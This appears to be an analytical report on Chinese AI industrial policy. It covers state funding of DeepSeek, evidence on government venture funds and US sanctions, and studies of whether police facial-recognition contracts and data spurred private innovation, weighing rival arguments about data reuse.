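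State investors supplied little of DeepSeek's funding in June, then far more in October, when the valuation was much higher. This looks like caution, but Liang chose the investors himself, so the 2% figure reflects his choices at least as much as theirs. At least one state fund was willing to take the risk earlier and tried to invest 3 billion yuan in the first round.

The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* notes that critics in the United States point to waste and corruption in the state semiconductor funds that came before the national AI fund. The article replies that this criticism overlooks a recent shift to "platform state capitalism", in which the government manages its innovation ecosystem more like a platform. That may describe the new policy well, but the national AI fund gets nearly all of its money from the latest of those semiconductor funds, so the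 old problems probably affect it to some degree.

There is also evidence that private investors dislike having the government as a partner. In a Chinese field experiment by Colonnelli, Li and Liu, managers of private funds rated possible investors in their funds and, on average, preferred those without government ties. Beraja and colleagues cite the experiment as a warning about political interference. But the managers were rating investors in a fund, so the result can't be applied directly to an AI company choosing its shareholders.

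### What happens to the firms that get state money?

Beraja and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on results. They combined two commercial databases of investments with China's business registry and identified 1,863 government funds, with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. They then accounted for more than 90% of this money by tracing it through up to four layers of funds to companies that sell goods or services.

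Researchers identified AI firms by searching firms' registered business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "facial recognition". They found about 1.4 million firms, of which 9,623 had received a total of $184 billion from government funds, an average of about $19 million each. The search terms also included "automation" and "big data", so many of these companies probably do work very different from DeepSeek's.

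The researchers measured each firm's output by how many major AI software products it had made. These are their main comparisons:

- **Location.** Government funds are spread across the country roughly in line with AI firms, with somewhat more than their share in poorer provinces. Private funds cluster in richer ones, and some poor provinces have almost none.
- **Output before investment.** Firms that private funds chose had produced three times as much software as those that government funds chose.
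- **Output afterwards.** Software production at government-backed firms grew by about 500% by the end of 2023, faster than at privately backed firms. But the privately backed firms still had more software in total.
- **Local knowledge.** Firms with an investor from their own region later produced more than firms with an investor from elsewhere, although they had looked similar beforehand. This was true of both government and private funds.

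The growth figures flatter the government funds because their firms started from a much lower base. In this example, the starting ratio and the 500% come from the study, while the other numbers are invented:

| | Products at investment | Growth | Products later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-backed firm | 10 | 500% | 60 |
| Privately backed firm | 30 | 300% | 120 |

The government-backed firm grows faster, but the gap widens from 20 products to 60. Beraja and colleagues argue that government-backed firms' performance is hard to reconcile with theories that emphasise corruption or waste. It is evidence against the strongest version of those theories, in which officials give money to hopeless companies, but it doesn't show that the money caused the growth. Officials may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway or helped them in other ways.

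The study also tests whether government money attracts private money. Of the AI firms with government investors, 4,115 also had private venture investors, and the government invested first in about 71% of these. Private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. The effect was stronger among firms that had produced little software.

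Beraja and colleagues therefore suggest that private investors treat the government's choice as information, perhaps about which firms fit future policy. This is plausible, since the money is worth the same however it arrives. But direct investments may also come with other official support, and private investors could be responding to that. The researchers mention that the value of government connections may play a part.

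The 71% also leaves out firms that never attracted a private investor. Based on the published figures, about 8,400 AI firms received government money before any private venture money. Only about 2,900 of them, or 35%, had gone on to get private investment by 2023. Some of the others had only recently received government money and may have found private backers since.

SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* notes that whether the programme was worth its cost is still an open question. The study counts software, not profits or returns to taxpayers. It also doesn't compare small state stakes with large ones, or stakes with board seats to those without. It therefore provides evidence about receiving state money, but very little about having the state as an owner.

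The design could be extended to answer that question. One could compare firms that received similar amounts of state money at a similar age, some with a state director and some without, and see whether their research went in different directions. Registry records give the size of each state stake, and company filings list many of the directors.

### Foreign investors and American restrictions

Cheng and Lim suggest that one reason for keeping state stakes small is to help companies avoid scrutiny and sanctions abroad, especially from the United States. If so, it hasn't worked very well. In October 2019 the US government put five of the AI National Champions on its Entity List at once, citing their role in surveillance in Xinjiang. Their state shareholdings, as Cheng and Lim recorded them in December 2024, range from nothing to more than 40%:

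| Company | State equity |
|---|---|
| Hikvision | 41.6% |
| Yitu | 23.72% |
| iFlytek | 13.25% |
| SenseTime | 0 |
| Megvii | 0 |

The United States had already listed Huawei, which has no state shareholder either. In all of these cases, American officials cared more about what the company did or might do than about who owned it. A small state stake could still help a company with less sensitive products, but none of these cases is evidence of that.

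DeepSeek faced a possible American blacklisting before most of its state investors bought in. In June 2026 the trade publication DIGITIMES ran a headline, next to Li (2026), *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, about a delay in blacklisting the company. The state's known stake was then no more than 0.3%.

The October round could make DeepSeek's position somewhat worse, since it is now easier to present the company as state-backed. In 2021 the United States banned Americans from buying shares in China Mobile and China Telecom, though the ban doesn't automatically extend to firms in which the two companies own a small stake. Private shareholders can cause similar trouble. In January 2025 the US Defense Department added Tencent and CATL, DeepSeek's two largest outside investors, to its list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military.

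State ownership often doesn't affect whether Americans can invest in a Chinese AI company. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have banned some investments in these companies and required investors to report others, whether the company is private or state-owned. An American fund could therefore be unable to invest in DeepSeek even if the state owned no shares in it.

Foreign investors have more choice, and the terms of the state's stake matter to them. A state shareholder without votes, like China Telecom in DeepSeek, can't overrule them, but one with a golden share can veto decisions no matter how many ordinary shares they buy. Foreign investors might accept that risk in exchange for the protection of a well-connected partner, but they would need to know exactly which decisions the veto covers before they could price the risk.

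## Do government contracts and data make private AI firms more inventive?

Police contracts probably made Chinese facial-recognition firms more inventive in the 2010s, and the gains were largest where the police had the most cameras. The firms may also have reused police data in their commercial products, but this is less certain. The effect is probably much weaker for companies that build language models, because most of the text and code they train on is public.

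### How police work could lead to commercial products

Facial-recognition software has to learn from many images of the same people, taken from different angles and in different light. Chinese police forces have such images because they run networks of street cameras. A firm that wins a contract to analyse the video may be able to use it to train its software, then adapt the software to follow shoppers around a store. The same video can improve both the police product and the commercial one, because using data for one product doesn't use it up.

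Unlike data, engineers can't contribute to police and commercial projects at the same time. If a firm moves 20% of its commercial engineers to a police contract, the rest have to become 25% more productive to keep commercial output steady (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). The firm may also come to depend on one buyer and design products that nobody else wants.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, put these effects into a simple model. When a contract gives a firm more government data:

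change in commercial software = direct effect of the data + effect of better shared tools − effect of lost engineers − effect of collecting less private data

The total can be positive or negative. It can also be zero, if the firm could have obtained equally good data elsewhere.

### Comparing contracts with more and less data

The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and public security agencies, mostly police departments. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

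Chinese firms have to register new software with the industry ministry, so the researchers could count each firm's products. They trained a neural network on 13,000 hand-labelled examples to sort the products into commercial, government and general software.

The researchers couldn't see what data each firm received, so they counted the high-resolution cameras that governments in each prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) had bought by the date of the contract, and divided by the population. A dense camera network films the same face repeatedly, which is useful for training AI. The researchers classified a contract as data-rich if its prefecture was above the median, and as data-scarce otherwise. The first police contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532.

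They then calculated:

extra effect of data = (change at firms with data-rich contracts) − (change at firms with data-scarce contracts)

Both groups gained a police customer, with the money and official contacts that this brings, so the subtraction should remove most of those benefits. The calculation also allows for permanent differences between firms and for trends that affected all of them. These are the results three years after the first contract:

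| | Commercial products | Government products |
|---|---|---|
| Increase after a data-scarce contract | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Extra increase if the contract was data-rich | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Total increase after a data-rich contract | 7.7 | 8.5 |

The extra 1.9 commercial products equal about 20% of what the firms had made before their contracts. Based on the published standard error, the 95% confidence interval is 0.8 to 2.9, so the effect is clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain.

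Commercial software output also rises after a data-scarce contract, by three quarters as much as after a data-rich one. Some of that rise could still come from data, since every police force has some, but it could just as well come from money, reputation or experience.

The extra effect is also small compared with the whole industry's output. It adds up to about 720 commercial products across 387 firms, while firms that never won a government contract made about 38,000 over the period. Beraja and colleagues suggest that government data contributed to China's rise in facial recognition. That is plausible if the contracts went to the leading firms, but product counts can't show how large the contribution was.

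### Could something else explain the difference?

The researchers tested the main alternatives:

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Better firms win data-rich contracts | Compare output before the contract, and allow for firms' age, capital, funding and earlier software |
| Data-rich contracts pay more, come from richer places or involve different work | Allow for contract value, local income and the wording of the contract |
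| Winning the contract advertises a firm's quality | Look only at firms whose parent group already had a government contract |
| Political connections help the firm | Leave out Beijing and Shanghai, then leave out contracts in firms' home provinces |
| Firms register more minor updates | Count only new products and major versions |

The difference remained in every test. Firms with data-rich contracts were larger and had made more software beforehand, but their lead wasn't growing before the contract.

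However, one of the researchers' arguments about selection doesn't work. They repeated the comparison with police contracts as the data-rich group and contracts from bodies such as schools and banks as the data-scarce group. They say this is reassuring because better-funded firms won the data-rich contracts in this comparison, while less well-funded firms won them in the main one. But their summary table shows that better-funded firms won the data-rich contracts in both comparisons, so the same bias could affect both.

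The software classification is also a weak point, because the neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time. Some products labeled commercial may therefore be for governments. But if data-rich contracts had produced no extra commercial software, the network would have had to mislabel about 39% of the extra government products as commercial (1.9 of 4.8). That is unlikely, because it was very accurate on government software.

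The firms that won police contracts averaged about 26 each, but the study follows only what happened after the first. If a data-rich first contract helped a firm win more contracts, some of the extra software may be due to the later work. The study counts that software as part of the first contract's effect, which is reasonable when asking whether a contract helps but a problem when asking whether data help.

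The firms show little sign of having become dependent on the police. Before their data-rich contracts, they had made about as many commercial products as government ones. Adding the estimated increases lowers the commercial share only from 50% to 49%. But product counts don't measure revenue, so a firm with many commercial products could still get most of its income from one police department.

The sample also includes Hikvision, which counts as state-owned under a 30% rule. The results aren't broken down by ownership, so they describe facial-recognition firms in general, most of them presumably private. They can't show whether private firms gain more from such contracts than SOEs do.

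### Data, software or experience?

If data-rich contracts do cause the extra innovation, they could do so in several ways. A firm could reuse the video itself, the software it trained on the video, or general skills such as storing and searching huge amounts of video.

Firms produced more data-management software after data-rich contracts, so they probably learned something about managing data. Beraja and colleagues tested whether this learning explained the commercial gains by controlling for how much data-management software each firm had made before its contract, as a measure of how much it could benefit from such tools. The result hardly changed, and they concluded that the data or the trained software had an important direct effect.

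That conclusion is less secure than the main finding. Earlier data-management software is a rough measure of what a firm can learn, and it doesn't capture technical discoveries by engineers, such as how to recognise a blurred face in the rain. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), David Yang, one of the researchers, was more cautious about the reason: "Our speculation is that this happens because of algorithm spillover."

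### Unrest and the demand for surveillance

A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines why police forces buy the technology and whether political motives make the contracts less useful to firms. It combines data on the same firms and contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

Police forces bought more facial recognition after unrest. About 18 more unrest events in a prefecture in one quarter were associated with roughly 0.7 more police contracts in the next. Unrest and purchases could both rise because a city is growing, so the researchers also used the weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home but has no obvious connection to a police department's software budget. The relationship was even stronger when the researchers used the unrest predicted from the weather.

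The purchases also seem to have curbed unrest. When the weather favoured protest, the increase in unrest was about a quarter smaller in prefectures with much more police facial recognition than usual (one standard deviation above the mean) than in average prefectures. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies had no clear effect. The police also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

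*AI-tocracy* describes a cycle in which unrest leads to surveillance contracts, the contracts help firms innovate, and better technology helps the government prevent unrest. The paper calls a police contract "politically motivated" if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. This definition assumes a motive, as the paper acknowledges, because police may also buy cameras after a protest for ordinary reasons.

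Within two years of such a contract, firms had made about 11 more products than they otherwise would have, five of them commercial. To separate the effect of police work from that of winning any government contract, the researchers compared these firms with others whose first contracts came from non-police bodies in similarly restless prefectures. These are the extra commercial products after a police contract:

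| | Using actual unrest | Using unrest predicted from the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Allowing for firm size and contract value | 2.0 (not significant) | 1.6 |

Adjusting for size and value removes between half and two thirds of the difference. Beraja and colleagues argue that this adjustment goes too far, because money is one way a contract helps a firm. They are right if the question is whether police contracts encourage innovation. But testing whether the data matters requires removing the effect of the money, and on that question *AI-tocracy* provides much weaker evidence than the comparison of data-rich and data-scarce contracts.

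A political motive for awarding a contract does not seem to harm a firm's commercial work. Firms that received police contracts after unrest made at least as much commercial software as firms that received them in calmer times.

The results on exports and on other firms are less convincing:

- Firms with politically motivated contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with non-police contracts. Yet only 1% of firms with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so a simple comparison couldn't give a gap that large. The probable reason is that the calculation gives more weight to firms with more subsidiaries, in which case a few big groups may account for the result.
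- Firms that never won a contract made about 24 more products in the two years after unrest in their home prefecture. That is over twice the gain at firms that did win politically motivated contracts, and too large to be a plausible side effect of the contracts. More likely, unrest happened in places where the software industry was already growing.

Neither problem affects the main estimates directly, because most of the firms that won contracts weren't local, and the results held when the researchers allowed for each province's own changes over time. But the study covers only facial recognition, so it can't rule out harm elsewhere in the economy, such as a loss of engineers from medical imaging or robotics. In the working-paper version of the data study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned that demand from surveillance states could distort innovation and crowd out other uses of resources.

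### Are firms allowed to keep the data?

Cheng and Lim object that government contracts forbid the reuse this account depends on. Their main example is a contract under which Yitu supplied facial recognition to the Shanghai railway police. Yitu had to hand over all the material it developed for the project, including source code, and keep no copies. It also had to return the police data and delete them from its systems.

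A cloud services contract between Huawei and the Sichuan provincial government is just as strict. It requires Huawei to return or destroy all government data when the project ends, or pay a penalty of 30% of the contract's value. An Alibaba Cloud executive likewise described AI firms in smart-city projects as technical participants, with the government in charge of the data.

Cheng and Lim think that firms innovate after winning contracts because they have to adapt their products to the government's needs and receive money to do so. For training data, firms can use public datasets, their own records or artificial images. An engineer at a leading AI company told Cheng and Lim that firms preferred to use other sources rather than risk breaking the law.

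The Yitu contract seriously challenges the argument made by Beraja and colleagues because it seems to cover software as well as data. They anticipated that the law might stop firms from reusing government data, but argued that firms could still reuse algorithms trained on it. If Yitu really had to surrender everything it developed, it couldn't reuse those algorithms either, though it could keep the software it had before the project and whatever its engineers had learned.

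This objection doesn't refute the finding, because Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with one another, and firms in both groups were paid to adapt their products. Customisation can explain why firms produced more commercial software after police contracts. It doesn't easily explain why the increase was larger where there were more cameras, unless larger camera networks also require more difficult engineering. The researchers allowed for differences in the wording of contracts, but the wording may not show how hard the work was.

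Cheng and Lim also have limited evidence of actual practice. They describe two contracts in detail, and only Yitu's involves facial recognition. The other, Huawei's, dates from 2024, years after the contracts in both Beraja studies and after China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021. A ban also doesn't prove that firms obeyed it. Cheng and Lim don't rule out informal sharing, and in 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

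The paper's example of artificial data is a SenseTime patent for generating images of faces. The application dates from 2009, five years before SenseTime was founded, so the company must have acquired the patent from someone else. The patent therefore isn't evidence that data rules pushed SenseTime towards artificial images. The paper also raises the question of why firms file more patents after winning contracts, but the Beraja studies count registered software, not patents.

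The objection limits how far one can generalise. It makes the reuse of raw police video less likely, especially since 2021, and experience a more likely explanation than the original study suggests. If experience is what matters, giving firms more government data without challenging work might achieve little.

Researchers could settle much of this by reading more contracts, many of which are on the government's procurement website, and separating those that let a firm keep data or software from those that don't. If firms gain mainly by reusing what they keep, extra cameras should help firms whose contracts allow it much more than firms whose contracts don't. If they gain mainly from experience, the two groups should benefit about equally.

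### Do language models benefit in the same way?

Language models learn mainly from web pages, books and computer code. Cheng and Lim report that DeepSeek, for example, trains on public web data and public datasets, and they use this to question how important government data is to Chinese AI. But it is poor evidence about facial recognition, because the public internet has no good substitute for street video.

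The difference follows from the model Beraja and colleagues used. Government data help little if a firm can get similar data elsewhere. A language model might learn some police terminology from a police department's reports, but they would add very little to the trillions of words it already has.

Official guidance also steers most government bodies towards finished products. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's main planning agency, advise departments to handle common tasks, such as answering questions and drafting documents, with language models that are already on the market and registered with the regulator. A supplier of such a model gains a customer but may receive no training data.

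For specialised tasks such as assisting law enforcement or predicting market risks, departments may have a model trained on official data and expert knowledge. Such work is closer to the facial-recognition case, because the developer may see material that no rival has. But under the guidelines, departments should record the source, type and amount of the data, and keep state secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models. The guidelines encourage departments to share data with one another, but don't give suppliers the right to reuse it commercially.

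The guidelines may also reduce the number of buyers, because provinces are to provide models to the governments below them and counties should in principle not build their own. One company could therefore win the contract for a whole province, leaving its rivals with no sales there. That company would have many users to learn from, but it would depend more on a single customer than a firm that sells to dozens of police departments.

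Jiang (2024), writing for the *South China Morning Post*, counted 81 public contracts for language-model services in the first half of 2024, up from one a year earlier. By comparison, facial-recognition firms won an average of about 2,000 police contracts every six months from 2013 to 2019. The number of language-model contracts has probably risen a lot since 2024, but the guidelines favour shared models and payment by use, so future growth may come from larger bills rather than more contracts.

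### Data without a government contract

Governments can also help firms get data without giving them contracts. Under national trial rules in force since March 2025, a government can authorise an operator to process public data and sell the resulting products, usually without releasing the raw records. If this works well, a start-up could buy health or transport data that it could previously have used only by winning a contract.

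Shanghai's 2026 vouchers help AI developers buy high-quality training text from unrelated companies, according to a notice from the city's economy and information commission, *关于组织 2026 年度上海市"模塑申城"工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). Other vouchers cover rented computing power and the cost of using other companies' models. Firms don't have to work for the city to apply, so the scheme avoids some of the dependence on one buyer that contracts can create.

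Selling data to any firm also spreads the benefits more widely. Beraja and colleagues note that giving data to selected firms could discourage new competitors, even if the selected firms become more inventive. Open sales give no firm exclusive access, though large firms can afford more data.

Fairer bidding would also help. Trivium China's *Legislature seeks input on Government Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the draft revision China's legislature published in June 2026 would guarantee all businesses equal participation in a market worth over 3 trillion yuan a year. Firms without declared state ownership already compete successfully in at least one sensitive area, military AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they made up almost three quarters of the 338 suppliers in a dataset of Chinese military AI contracts and won 764 of the contracts.

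SOEs are another large group of customers, and they have valuable data about power stations, oil fields and factories. Sinolytics' *Chinese AI* reports a survey of 97 SOEs in which 24% had launched their own language models or developed one with a partner. The most common use in the survey was a knowledge assistant, at 72%.

A knowledge assistant usually searches a company's documents and passes the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The model doesn't have to be trained on the documents, and its developer may never see them. The developer can still learn which features customers want and where its model fails.

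Developing models jointly with customers gives private firms more opportunity to learn in the way that facial recognition firms did. A firm that helps a power company predict equipment failures could use the experience to build a similar product for factories, even if it can't keep any of the data. Government and SOE contracts may therefore matter most for AI that works with video, medical scans or industrial sensors, where the public internet is a poor substitute for the customer's own data.
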